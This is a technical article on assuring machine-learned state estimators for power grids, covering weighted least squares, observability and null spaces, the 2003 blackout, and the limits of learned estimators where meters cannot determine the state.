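# Assuring machine-learned state estimators in critical infrastructure: physical consistency, unobservable regions and safe operation

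## What state estimators do and what it means to assure one

A state estimator is a program that infers the condition of a whole physical system from incomplete and noisy measurements. Power companies have run state estimators in their control rooms for decades, and the operators of water networks and nuclear plants face versions of the same problem. In the classical design, engineers write down the physics of the system and a solver searches for the condition that best fits the meter readings. In newer designs, a model fitted to data, usually a neural network, does some or all of that work. People, and sometimes automatic controls, act on the estimates. Assuring an estimator means establishing whether there are good grounds for acting on them.

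### From meter readings to a state

An operator in a transmission control room has to keep the power on every line below the level at which the conductor overheats, and keep the voltage at every bus (a node where lines, generators or loads connect) within a permitted band. Meters cover only some lines and buses, some readings arrive late, and a few are wrong.

Physical laws let operators calculate much of what they do not measure. Alternating voltage at a bus has a magnitude and a phase angle, which is the timing of its wave relative to the wave at a reference bus. The magnitude and angle at every bus, together with the layout and electrical constants of the network, are enough to calculate the flow on every line. These magnitudes and angles are therefore called the state. A grid with N buses has 2N − 1 unknowns, because the angle at the reference bus is zero by definition.

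De La Varga, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability*, write the link between readings and state in the usual form:

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the state, e is the measurement error, and h is the physical model, which gives the readings that a state x would produce on perfect meters. For the active power flowing from bus i to bus j, the relevant entry of h is

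P = V_i² ĝ − V_i V_j (g cos θ + b sin θ)

where V_i and V_j are the two voltage magnitudes, θ is the angle difference between the buses, and ĝ, g and b are constants of the line. The entry holds only while the line is in service. So h contains a map of which lines are connected as well as the laws of electricity, and a wrong map makes h wrong however good the meters are.

Weighted least squares (WLS), the standard classical estimator, picks the state that minimises

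(z − h(x))ᵀ W (z − h(x))

W is a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1/σ² for each meter, where σ is the standard deviation of that meter's error, so more precise meters have more influence on the estimate. Because h is nonlinear, the solver uses the Gauss–Newton method, which starts from a guess and updates it repeatedly. At each step, it computes the mismatch r = z − h(x) and the Jacobian H, the matrix of rates at which each measurement changes with each state variable. It then solves the linear system (HᵀWH) Δx = HᵀW r and adds Δx to the guess, repeating until Δx is negligible. Sometimes the steps never converge, and the solver produces no estimate.

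### Residuals and bad data

The final values of r are the residuals, the differences between the actual measurements and the values that the estimated state implies. The estimator uses them to check for bad data. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (2013) lists time skews, communication failures, uncertain parameters and infrequent calibration as sources of corrupted readings. It describes two traditional tests, the chi-squared test, which detects bad data, and the largest-normalised-residual test, which identifies the measurement responsible.

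The chi-squared test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by its σ². If the errors are Gaussian and the model is right, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, for m measurements and n state variables. A sum above the chosen percentile means that something is probably wrong, but does not show where. The second test divides each residual by its expected standard deviation, taken from the residual covariance matrix Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ, where R is the covariance of the meter errors. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) treats the measurement with the largest normalised residual as suspect if that residual exceeds 3. The estimator then discards the measurement and runs again, or, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) notes, corrects it by subtracting its estimated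 error.

A simple example shows what the tests can and cannot do. Two voltmeters measure the same bus, one with σ = 0.01 and the other with σ = 0.02 (in units of the nominal voltage). The first reads 1.00 and the second 1.10. WLS weights them four to one and returns 1.02. The chi-squared sum is 20, far above the 95% limit of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, so the test raises an alarm. But both normalised residuals are 4.47, so they do not show which meter is faulty, and if either meter is removed, the other fits perfectly and passes every test. One spare measurement is enough to detect an error, but more are needed to identify the faulty meter. Both tests also assume that h is correct, so an error in the line map can make many meters appear faulty.

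### Observability

A system is observable when the measurements determine the state uniquely. In the linearised problem, this means that H has full column rank, so any change in the state variables changes at least one measurement. The changes that leave every measurement the same form the null space of H, which defines the unobservable region. Observability requires at least as many measurements as unknowns, but that is not sufficient, since a dozen meters in one substation may leave a distant one undetermined. Transmission networks have a comfortable margin. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, cite a rule of thumb of about four measurements per bus, and 3.2 to 4.6 per bus at the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, against slightly under two unknowns per bus. Distribution networks, the lower-voltage grids that reach homes and businesses, usually have no such margin. They have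 many smart meters, but as De La Varga and colleagues explain, the readings arrive too late for real-time use, and the measurements that do arrive in time can number fewer than the unknowns.

### What a learned estimator replaces

In the classical routine, software first works out which lines are connected and whether the system is observable, then solves WLS, then tests for bad data and solves again if it finds any. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer*, point out that a neural network trained end to end could in principle handle topology identification, estimation and outliers together, given enough representative data. Many designs are less ambitious, and De La Varga and colleagues distinguish two common ones. In the first, a network maps the available measurements straight to the state, replacing WLS in live operation. In the second, the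 network only predicts the missing readings, and WLS treats these pseudo-measurements as extra meter readings with low weight.

WLS finds the state that best fits the current readings. A direct map trained on squared error instead approximates the average state among training cases with similar readings. It can therefore produce an answer where there are too few sensors, because it fills the gaps from past cases. But training requires past states, and nobody has ever measured a full state. De La Varga and colleagues use WLS estimates computed afterwards, once the late smart-meter data have come in. Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System Using Field PMU Data*, take about 70 historical snapshots of a US transmission system, sample new loads from them, and run a power-flow solver 25,000 times to make training examples.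 In both cases the network learns from a physical model's output, including any errors that model makes.

Machine-learned estimators appeal to operators partly because sensors are scarce. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are meters that report the magnitude and angle of voltage and current, with time stamps, often 30 times a second. In the system that Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues studied, PMUs directly monitor about 133 of 1,493 buses, or 9%. A classical estimator cannot determine the system's state from PMU data alone, while their neural network can at least return an estimate.

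Speed is the other selling point. When reports arrive 30 times a second, an estimator has about 33 milliseconds per answer. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (Moshtagh, Azimian and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for several estimators on simulated grids. In the table below, "SCADA" is supervisory control and data acquisition, the older, slower telemetry that most control rooms rely on.

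| Estimator | 118 buses: time | 118 buses: mean angle error | 2,000 buses: time | 2,000 buses: mean angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on SCADA data | 1.24 s | 0.306° | 133 s | 2.121° |
| Linear least squares on PMU data | 8.2 ms | 0.143° | 1.27 s | 0.138° |
| Plain neural network | 0.1 ms | 0.230° | 0.2 ms | 0.097° |
| Graph neural network | 0.9 ms | 0.027° | 19 ms | 0.064° |

The learned estimators also used far fewer PMUs, at 120 buses instead of 512 on the larger grid. The comparison favours them, though, because the SCADA estimator had 20% noise on its power readings and 10% on its voltages, where Puech and colleagues assume 2% and 1%. The classical methods also ran in MATLAB, and Puech and colleagues complain that published speed-ups often compare a neural solver on a graphics processor with classical code that leaves most of a modern CPU idle. They ran both kinds of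 solver on good hardware for the related power-flow problem (finding voltages from known injections). Their fastest network was at most about twice as fast as the classical solver on grids of up to 500 buses, and 28 to 29 times as fast on 2,000 and 10,000 buses, which is a large gain but far below a factor of thousands.

Learned estimators can be slow. The generative estimator in *Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching* (2026) draws many plausible states instead of one. It takes 15.3 seconds per snapshot of a 33-bus feeder on a top-end graphics processor, although an accelerated version takes 0.23 seconds.

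WLS works best with Gaussian errors, but real meter errors are not always Gaussian. In 2025 simulations, Moshtagh and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with an asymmetric two-component mixture that stayed within the 1% tolerance of the PMU standard. The voltage error of linear least squares rose from 0.270% to 0.492%, while that of the plain neural network rose from 0.161% to 0.173%. This is decent evidence that a network can stay accurate under non-Gaussian noise of a kind it has trained on.

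### From measurement to consequence

Grid operators' decisions depend on the state estimate. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's April 2004 final report on the 2003 blackout, describes how control rooms used it. SCADA gathers readings in cycles of a few seconds to several minutes, and the state estimator reconciles them into one picture of voltages and flows. Contingency analysis uses that picture to simulate the loss of individual lines and generators and check for overloads that would follow. If it finds one, the operator changes generator outputs or, as a last resort, cuts off customers. The grid must be able to survive any single loss at all times (the "N-1 criterion"), and after a loss operators have 30 minutes to make it ready for the next.

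An error in the state estimate can have physical consequences. Suppose a line is loaded to 105% of its limit but the estimate is 85%. Contingency analysis starts from an incorrect base case, no warning appears, and the operator does nothing. The conductor heats, sags and may touch a tree. If it does, protective equipment disconnects the line, and its power shifts to neighbouring lines that may already be close to their own limits.

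In that story the estimate is advisory and affects the grid only through a person. Other functions, such as automatic generation control, act without one, continuously adjusting power plants to match demand with no operator approving each change. This matters for assurance because an estimator that feeds an automatic controller can do harm before anyone has looked at its output. A person in the loop can notice an odd number or telephone a neighbouring control room. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024) call for interfaces that let people validate what machine-learned tools produce, in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, a review for the US Department of Energy. But people need something to validate the output against, and the events of 2003 suggest that operators can trust an out-of-date screen over what they are told by telephone.

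### The blackout of August 14, 2003

Shortly after 4 p.m. Eastern time on August 14, 2003, a cascade of line and generator failures cut power to an area of the northeastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people, interrupting 61,800 megawatts of load. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The cascade began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy and its neighbours. MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes. At about 12:15 it produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch, because its model showed a 230-kilovolt line in Indiana as connected when the line was out of service. Nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would send the line's status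 to the estimator. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good solution at 13:00 and a contingency analysis at 13:07. The analyst had switched off the estimator's automatic trigger to troubleshoot, and went to lunch without switching it back on.

MISO staff discovered this at about 14:40 and turned the trigger back on, but the estimator failed again. A second line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02, and its status had no automatic link to MISO's model either. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service. The engineer kept trying to solve the model with the line in service until about 15:29, when a call to the neighbouring coordinator established that it was out. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and full automatic operation returned by 16:04, about two minutes before the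 cascade started. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force considered the tools effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, a period of three hours and 49 minutes.

During those hours MISO could not see that, after a large generating unit at Eastlake was lost at 13:31, the failure of one more major line would overload others. FirstEnergy's operators could not notice this either, because their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14 without their knowledge and they used out-of-date information to discount what outside callers told them. By about 15:46, when the operators understood how serious the situation was, the only remedy left was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

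The Task Force sorts the causes of the blackout into four groups: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its poor awareness that afternoon, its failure to trim trees, and the weak diagnostic support from reliability coordinators. The state estimator's failure belongs in the last group and should not be called the cause of the blackout. MISO also regarded the tool as still under development at the time. The failure removed an early warning, but it is unclear whether FirstEnergy would have acted on one.

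MISO's estimator had an incorrect model of the network that did not fit the readings, and its visible failure led people to look for the missing line. A learned estimator might not have given that warning. Puech and colleagues count it as an advantage that theirs always returns an estimate, even when WLS fails to converge. On small test grids, its error in those cases was only about 10% higher than elsewhere, so this is a real advantage when data are sparse. But with an incorrect network model, a plausible estimate might have left MISO worse off than no estimate. An operator can restore the warning by computing and testing residuals for the learned estimator's output, but somebody has to design in that extra step. Line changes are not rare. In six months of snapshots from one US utility, Moshtagh and colleagues found that the number of connected branches changed by about two, on average,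 from one snapshot to the next.

### What assurance means

The international vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within limits, with a stated uncertainty, for a stated period and under stated conditions. For a state estimator, a claim might be that from June to September, with the network in one of the listed configurations and at least 120 of its 133 metered buses reporting, the estimate understates the loading of a major line by more than 5% in fewer than one scan in 100,000. "The estimator is safe" does not qualify because it specifies no limits, period or conditions. An assurance case is the structured argument that gathers evidence for a claim.

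The more that depends on an estimator, the stronger the grounds for confidence in it must be. An estimator that provides a second opinion alongside a classical one needs weaker grounds than one that drives a controller. The standard expressly excludes vocabulary for assuring a service in ongoing operation. That omission matters here because for about an hour of MISO's outage, from the good solution at 13:00 until the Stuart–Atlanta line tripped at 14:02, the estimator's mathematics was sound but its trigger was off.

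Accuracy is how close estimates are to the truth on some set of cases. It is usually evidence for a claim rather than the claim itself. On held-out simulated data, the better of the two networks that Moshtagh and colleagues tested in 2026 had a mean angle error of 0.041°. On five minutes of field data, the figure was 0.851°, measured against other imperfect measurements because the true state was unknown. An average also doesn't show where errors occur. By the flow equation above, an error of half a degree in the angle difference across a short line with a reactance of 0.01 per unit (on the usual 100-megavolt-ampere base) misstates its flow by about 87 megawatts. Across a line with ten times the reactance, the same error misstates the flow by under 9 megawatts, so it could be harmless there but hide an overload on the first line.

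Software is reliable if it keeps performing as required over time. A network that returns an answer every 33 milliseconds may look reliable on an uptime chart even if its answers are wrong for hours. In the electricity industry, reliability also means delivering power to customers within accepted standards.

Security has two senses as well. In computing, it means protection against attacks, which are malicious actions that could cause faults or losses. An estimator that is well defended against attacks can still fail on an ordinary hot day. Grid engineers use the word for the electric system's ability to withstand sudden disturbances. The Task Force's later simulations showed that the grid was secure in this sense immediately before 15:05 on August 14, when it could have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies. Then a FirstEnergy line touched a tree and tripped, and the grid was no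 longer secure. MISO had no working contingency analysis immediately before or after the trip, so it could not confirm that the grid was secure beforehand and got no warning when that changed.

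## What happens where the sensors cannot determine the state

Even with accurate meters and a correct network map, the readings may not determine the whole state. Some changes in the state leave every reading unchanged, and no estimator, classical or learned, can recover them from the readings alone. Weighted least squares often returns no estimate in this situation, but a learned estimator still returns a full state, using its training data to fill in what the readings leave undetermined. This works as long as the system behaves as it did when that data was collected.

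### The null space

Near an operating point the measurement equation is roughly linear, so z = Hx + e. Suppose that some nonzero vector v satisfies Hv = 0. Then

H(x + v) = Hx + Hv = Hx

and the states x and x + v produce identical measurements. So does x + tv, for every number t. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Area Distribution System State Estimation*, call such a v, a nonzero member of the null space of H, an unobservable state.

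Every grid has one harmless null direction. Power flows depend on differences between voltage angles, so adding the same constant to all the angles does not change the flows or the power readings. Engineers remove the ambiguity by setting the reference angle to zero. Dabush, Kroizer and Routtenberg (2021), in *State Estimation in Unobservable Power Systems via Graph Signal Processing Tools*, define a network as observable when this uniform shift is the only change that does not affect the readings.

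The same reasoning gives a test for individual quantities, such as the flow on one line. This is often more useful than a verdict on the whole grid, because operators mostly want to know particular quantities. If the flow is cᵀx, where c is a list of coefficients, the readings determine it if and only if cᵀv = 0 for every v in the null space. A grid can therefore be unobservable as a whole while the meters still determine the flow on most of its lines. The test is reliable only if H is correct, and H depends on the map of connected lines. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, MISO had a line wrongly marked as in service, so the test would have been applied to a network that differed from the real one.

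If v is a null direction of H, so that Hv = 0, then HᵀWHv = 0. The matrix in the WLS Gauss–Newton step is therefore singular, and the step has no unique solution. The residuals are also the same for every state along v, so they cannot be used to choose between those states. Mestav, Luengo-Rozas and Tong (2018) conclude in *Bayesian State Estimation for Unobservable Distribution Systems via Deep Learning* that a small WLS fitting error does not imply a small estimation error, and that the estimate can be far from the true state even without measurement noise.

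Operators of distribution networks usually make up for missing sensors with pseudo-measurements. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pseudo-measurement of the power drawn at every load bus is enough to make a distribution network fully observable. They acknowledge that this assumes no new information, since any historical figure with a large standard deviation will do. Some of the missing values are known without a forecast. In their large test network, only 1,335 of 4,512 primary nodes have loads, and the injected power at all the others is exactly zero. But a rank test that counts pseudo-measurements as readings will pass on almost any feeder, so a test of what the sensors determine has to use only the live meters and the zero-injection equations.

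### Two lines and one meter

A substation feeds two lines, A and B, with loads a and b in arbitrary units. Only A has a meter. The state is x = (a, b), the measurement matrix is H = [1 0], and v = (0, 1) is in the null space of H because changing b does not affect the reading. The total power entering the substation, s = a + b, is also unmetered.

B has historically carried 0.8 times as much as A. When the meter reads 50, an estimator trained on that history returns b = 40, half of B's rating of 80. Then customers along B install vehicle chargers, and the load on B rises to 95.

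| | Before the chargers | After: truth | After: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on A (metered) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Load on B (no meter) | 40 | 95 | 40 |
| Power into the substation | 90 | 145 | 90 |
| Residual at A's meter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does s = a + b hold? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B as a share of its rating | 50% | 119% | 50% |

The estimate in the last column fits the only reading exactly and satisfies the power balance, so neither a residual test nor a check of the network equations raises an alarm. The operator's screen shows line B at about half its rating when it is actually 19% over.

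A meter on B would help, and so would a meter on the incoming supply, since B is then 145 − 50 = 95. The supply meter adds the row [1 1] to H, so no nonzero vector v satisfies Hv = 0. A more precise meter on A would not help, nor would a larger neural network or another ten years of data from before the chargers.

### What training on squared error puts in the gap

The estimate of 40 is what the usual training method is designed to produce. As Mestav and colleagues recall from standard estimation theory, the estimator that minimises the mean squared error is E[x | z], the average state among all the cases that share the reading z. To see why, take any estimator f and split its error:

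E‖x − f(z)‖² = E‖x − E[x | z]‖² + E‖E[x | z] − f(z)‖²

The first term does not depend on f. The second is zero when f(z) = E[x | z], so that is the best choice. A network trained on squared error approximates this function over the training data.

Bayes' rule shows how this average depends on the prior in an unobservable direction v. After a reading z, the probability of a state x is proportional to p(z | x) p(x), where p(x) is the prior, the probability of x before the reading. The factor p(z | x) depends on x only through Hx, so it is the same at x and x + tv. The reading therefore does not change the relative odds of x and x + tv, which come from the prior. A reading on A can still shift the estimate for B, but only because A and B moved together in the training data. The factor of 0.8 describes that historical pattern and does not follow from any law of physics.

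The first term of the split is also the lowest test error that any estimator can reach. Suppose in the historical data b = 0.8a + u, where u is random variation with mean zero and standard deviation 3, unrelated to a. With a perfect meter on A, the best possible estimate of b is 0.8a, and its typical error on held-out data is 3 units. A better architecture cannot reduce this error, and more data can only bring the network closer to 0.8a.

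The small test error, 3 units on a line rated at 80, measures how regular the customers on B used to be. It does not indicate how the estimator would respond to a change on B, because such a change affects none of the estimator's inputs. Once the chargers are running, the error is 55 units, about 18 times the test figure.

Averaging can hide an overload even when the training data includes it. Suppose that the chargers run one evening in ten and that, when A reads 50, B carries 95 with the chargers running and 40 without them. The mean is 45.5, so the estimator returns 45.5 whenever A reads 50. That load never occurs, and the estimator misses every overload even though it minimises the squared error as intended. Mestav and colleagues point out that their method could instead minimise the absolute error or return the most probable state, but here both would give 40. An operator needs to know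 that the history implies a one-in-ten chance of overload, and no single-valued estimate can convey that.

### Nearly unobservable directions

Real meters rarely leave a direction completely unobserved. Heavier load on B slightly lowers the voltage at the substation, so a voltmeter there provides some evidence about that load. Suppose each unit of load on either line lowers the voltage by 0.0001 of its nominal value, and the voltmeter's error has a standard deviation of 0.01. H now has full column rank, so the system passes the observability test.

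However, the voltage reading is very weak evidence of the extra load. The extra 55 units from the chargers lower the voltage by 0.0055, about half the standard deviation of the voltmeter's error. WLS converts the voltage back into a load, but this divides the voltmeter's error by 0.0001, so an ordinary error of 0.01 becomes an error of 100 units on a line rated at 80.

It is natural to hope that a learned estimator would do better. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, prove a limit that applies to any continuous method, learned or not. ("Kernel" is another word for null space.) The argument needs only the triangle inequality. Let f be an estimator, and let x and x' be two states whose noise-free readings differ by at most η. Suppose that f recovers each state from its noise-free reading with an error of at most β. Then

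‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖x − f(Hx)‖ + ‖f(Hx) − f(Hx')‖ + ‖f(Hx') − x'‖ ≤ 2β + ‖f(Hx) − f(Hx')‖

so the two estimates must differ by at least ‖x − x'‖ − 2β. Dividing by the distance between the readings, which is no more than η, gives the sensitivity of f, meaning the change in its output per unit of change in its input:

sensitivity ≥ (‖x − x'‖ − 2β) / η

Gottschling and colleagues use a single number for both β and η. Keeping them separate makes the bound easier to apply to a grid, where loads and voltages have different units. The derivation doesn't use the linearity of H, so it also holds for the full nonlinear model h.

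When only A is metered, the states (50, 40) and (50, 95) give identical readings, so f must return the same answer for both. The first inequality then gives 55 ≤ 2β, so any estimator is wrong by at least 27.5 units in at least one of the two cases.

With the voltmeter added, η = 0.0055. Suppose a developer wants both states recovered to within 10 units. The estimate must then change by at least 35 units when the voltmeter reading changes by 0.0055, a sensitivity of about 6,400 units of load per unit of voltage. But the voltmeter's error is larger than 0.0055 more than half the time. If B carries 40 and the voltmeter reads 0.0055 low, the input is identical to the noise-free reading for 95, so the estimator returns at least 85 and raises a false alarm. If B carries 95 and the voltmeter reads 0.0055 high, the estimator returns at most 50 and misses the overload.

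The peer-reviewed version of *The Troublesome Kernel*, which *SIAM Review* published in 2025, also reports the trade-off and its extension to nearly unobservable directions.

In an experiment that isolates the effect of the null space, Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a brain scan from a fifth of the measurements that a full scan would take. They had drawn two artificial details into the scan. A Mickey Mouse figure lay in the null space, while a thumb changed the measurements substantially. When they then gave the network measurements of the same brain without either detail, its reconstruction included Mickey Mouse but correctly omitted the thumb.

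The paper also rules out overfitting as the explanation. Adding the test images to the training set would not fix the problem, because a method can do well on every image in both sets and still insert false details into similar images outside them.

This experimental evidence all comes from imaging, chiefly magnetic resonance scans, X-ray tomography and microscopy. The inequality also holds for power grids because it is purely geometric, but the problem may not be equally severe there. Its severity depends on how many nearly unobservable directions a grid has and how far its loads can move along them. A typical scan with a quarter of the usual measurements has 65,536 unknowns and a null space of 49,152 dimensions. A sparsely metered feeder might resemble this, but a well-metered transmission grid does not.

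*To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question* (Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, 2022) treats the case where H has full rank but is close to losing it. The smallest singular value of H, σₙ, is the smallest factor by which H scales a change in the state. If an estimator has to handle every possible state and its worst error on noise-free readings is η (here an error in the estimate, not the gap between readings it stood for above), then some measurement error of size ε will throw its output off by at least ε/σₙ − η. In the two-line example σₙ is about 0.0001, so an estimator that is always within 10 units on noise-free readings can be out by 90 units when the voltmeter errs by 0.01.

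Evangelista and colleagues also describe the two extremes. The pseudo-inverse, which amounts to least squares with equal weights, is perfect on clean readings but highly unstable on noisy ones. An estimator that always returns the average state is perfectly stable but makes no use of the meter readings. Learned estimators fall between these extremes, at a point that depends largely on the training data. Gottschling and colleagues show this with three networks trained on the same images but with different amounts of noise in the measurements. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable. Evangelista and colleagues' own experiments are on removing blur from images, so here too only the mathematics carries over to the grid, not the experimental results.

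The two-line estimator's history gives a value for B of 40, give or take 3, and the voltmeter gives 95, give or take 100. The estimator that minimises the mean squared error weights these by their precision, so the voltmeter gets a weight of 3²/(3² + 100²), or about 0.0009, and the estimate moves from 40 to 40.05. This estimator is very stable, and it would pass any test that adds noise to its inputs and checks that the output barely changes. It is stable because it has learned to give almost no weight to the only meter that responds to B. For the same reason, Gottschling and colleagues stress that a method can invent or omit details without being unstable.

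### Losing meters

A grid that was observable when engineers designed its metering can become unobservable when equipment fails. In *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested how a classical and a learned estimator perform as meters fail.

Their learned estimator uses two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, which are neural networks trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables and not retrained for the grid. The models receive a table of 500 past snapshots, each with its meter readings and the WLS estimate from a time when every meter worked. From this table and the current readings, they predict the missing state. They use neither H nor the network map, except in a last step that converts predicted angle differences into angles. When a meter fails, the models use the table without that meter's column.

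Jolotia and Pareek simulated a 30-bus and a 118-bus transmission system and a 33-bus distribution feeder, and ran 100 estimations at each level of meter loss. As a baseline, they used the "context mean", each bus's average over the past snapshots. An estimator that is no more accurate than this baseline gains nothing useful from the current readings.

Removing meters of only one type did little to reduce observability. With 95% of the flow meters gone, WLS still converged on the 118-bus system, though its angle error rose by a factor of 7.7, to 0.249°. With 95% of the injection meters gone, the error rose by a factor of only 1.6, to 0.051°.

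The results differed when meters of every type were removed at random. On the two transmission systems, WLS converged on all 100 snapshots when at least 75% of the meters remained, but returned no estimates at 50% or below. The 118-bus system failed at 50% even though it still had 362 readings for 235 unknowns, because some direction of the state affected none of the readings.

The learned estimator returned a full state at every level of meter availability tested. Its errors were 11 to 57 times smaller than those of the context mean with all the meters working, and 1.3 to 4.0 times smaller with 5% of the meters left.

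WLS, the classical method, does not reliably stop when the meters cannot determine the state. The 33-bus feeder is radial (its lines branch out from one source without forming loops), and losing every meter at one bus was enough to make it unobservable. WLS still produced angle estimates for it, with a larger error than the context mean, and the standard bad-data checks did not reveal the problem.

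The condition number of the matrix HᵀWH, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, did give a clear warning. Jolotia and Pareek found that it stayed below 10¹³ whenever H had full rank and exceeded 10³² whenever H did not. The gap is wide enough that a control room can use this one calculation to check whether the meters still determine the state. The calculation needs H, but the learned method does not, so an operator who adopted that method and retired the physical model would lose the warning.

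Jolotia and Pareek argue that an estimate is worth having even where the sensors cannot determine the state. Meters and communication links fail in normal service, WLS fails abruptly when enough of them do, and a control room without an estimate has no starting point for contingency analysis. Their method degraded gradually and beat the historical average throughout. When they cut all the meters at up to eight of the best-connected buses, its angle error stayed within 4.4 times its full-metering value and its voltage error within 1.3 times. At 5% metering, its error was between a quarter and three-quarters of the historical average's, which I consider a real improvement on guessing.

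For assurance, the problem is that the estimator's output does not show how much of it comes from current measurements. A state vector computed from 5% of the meters has the same format as one computed from all of them, and contingency analysis will accept either. Where the error is only 1.3 times smaller than the historical average's, most of what appears on the screen comes from past data but is presented as a measurement of the present. Jolotia and Pareek also drew their test snapshots from the same distribution of loads as the past snapshots in the table. Their errors at low metering therefore measure the spread of familiar conditions, like the 3 units in the two-line example. The tests include no case like the chargers.

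They acknowledge that the comparison with WLS is also uneven, because only the learned method has access to the history. When they gave the same 500 snapshots to ridge regression, a simple linear method, its voltage error at full metering was at most 1.6 times that of the foundation models, and its angle error was lower than theirs on the two smaller networks. Much of the benefit evidently comes from the history.

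The two positions are compatible if the control room marks the estimated flows that the readings do not determine. It can find these flows by running the rank test on the live meters and applying the cᵀv test to each important line. The operator then has the learned estimate for line B and knows that it is a forecast.

### The case for using a prior

If the readings are compatible with infinitely many states, any method that returns one of them has used other information to choose it. This is the best defence of filling the gap from history. Mestav and colleagues argue that the choice should be explicit. Pseudo-measurements also use history, but they consider this approach ad hoc, with no assurance about the quality of the result. A Bayesian estimator starts from a probability distribution over states and updates it with the available readings, however few. It does not require observability,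 and it minimises the error in the state itself, whereas WLS minimises the mismatch with the readings.

The practical difficulty is that nobody has the distribution. Mestav and colleagues build it in steps:

1. They use smart-meter records to learn how the net power injected at each bus varies.
2. They draw random injections from the learned distribution and solve the power-flow equations to get a complete state for each draw.
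3. They calculate the readings that the real-time meters would give in that state and add random measurement noise.
4. They train a deep neural network on the resulting pairs of readings and states, so that it approximates E[x | z].

In live operation, the network needs only one quick pass per set of readings. In simulations, it was considerably more accurate than methods based on pseudo-measurements, including those that generate them with neural networks. Mestav and colleagues also drew their test data from a distribution learned in a different year from the training data, and the estimator still performed well. This is useful evidence about ordinary drift from year to year, but much weaker evidence about a new kind of load concentrated on one line.

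Dabush and colleagues base their prior on an assumption about the grid rather than on historical data. They assume that the state is smooth, meaning that connected buses have similar voltage angles, and add a penalty on the differences to the WLS objective. Their estimator works without observability and outperformed common alternatives in simulations of a 118-bus system. It uses only current readings, so it has no training data that new chargers could make obsolete. But in the simplified linear model that they start from, the flow on a line is proportional to the angle difference across it, so the penalty favours small flows wherever the readings do not determine them. For line B it would return a load of about zero, which is further from 95 than the historical estimate was. They justify the smoothness assumption for normal operating conditions, which do not include an overloaded line.

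The advantage of a learned prior is that engineers can inspect and correct it. They can check what the distribution assumes about B against the latest smart-meter records and retrain the network when the two disagree. The chargers would show up in those records within hours or days, and after retraining, the estimator would estimate B at about 95 when A reads 50.

The Bayesian guarantee covers the average over the assumed distribution and is strong if that distribution is right. It does not cover the period from the evening the chargers first switch on until a retrained network goes into service. During that period, the estimate for B is wrong by 55 units, and no live reading reveals the error.

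## How physical laws are built into a learned estimator

A neural network trained only on past cases contains no circuit equations. Engineers can add them to the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes), to a solver that runs after the network, or to the structure of the estimator. Where they add the equations determines how strictly the output must satisfy them.

Kirchhoff's laws require the power entering a bus to equal the power leaving it. In a sense, every list of voltage magnitudes and angles obeys them, because the physical model h turns the list into line flows, and the flows at each bus add up to some injection there. But a poor list may imply false injections, such as 60 kilowatts entering the grid at a bus where nothing is connected. An estimate x̂ is therefore physically consistent to the extent that h(x̂) agrees with the live readings, within meter error, and with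 facts that are certain, such as a zero injection.

### Direct regression

The simplest design is the direct map f from the readings z to a state. Training minimises

loss = average of ‖f(z) − x*‖²

where x* is the reference state for each past case.

This loss does not include the physical model h. *Deep Statistical Solver for Distribution System State Estimation* (Habib, 2022) describes an early attempt to add some physics by deleting connections inside the neural network wherever the grid had no line between the corresponding buses. This limits which readings can affect which estimates, but the output can still imply any injection.

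The weakness shows up in the line flows. For a line with resistance r_L and reactance x_L, near nominal voltage and in per-unit quantities, the active flow is roughly

P ≈ (r_L ΔV + x_L Δθ) / (r_L² + x_L²)

where ΔV and Δθ are the differences in voltage magnitude and angle between its two ends. A short line has a small impedance, which is why an error of half a degree misstated its flow by 87 megawatts in the earlier example.

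The loss adds up errors bus by bus, so it is the same whether the estimated angles at two neighbouring buses are both 0.002 radians too high or one is 0.002 too high and the other 0.002 too low. If the line between them has a reactance of 0.01 per unit and negligible resistance, the first case causes no flow error, but the second causes an error of 0.4 per unit, or 40 megawatts on the usual 100 MVA base.

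More generally, if the angle errors at the two ends have standard deviation s and correlation k, the flow error has standard deviation s√(2(1 − k))/x_L. With s = 0.002, this standard deviation is 28 megawatts when the errors are uncorrelated and 2.8 megawatts when their correlation is 0.99, although the average angle error is the same in both cases.

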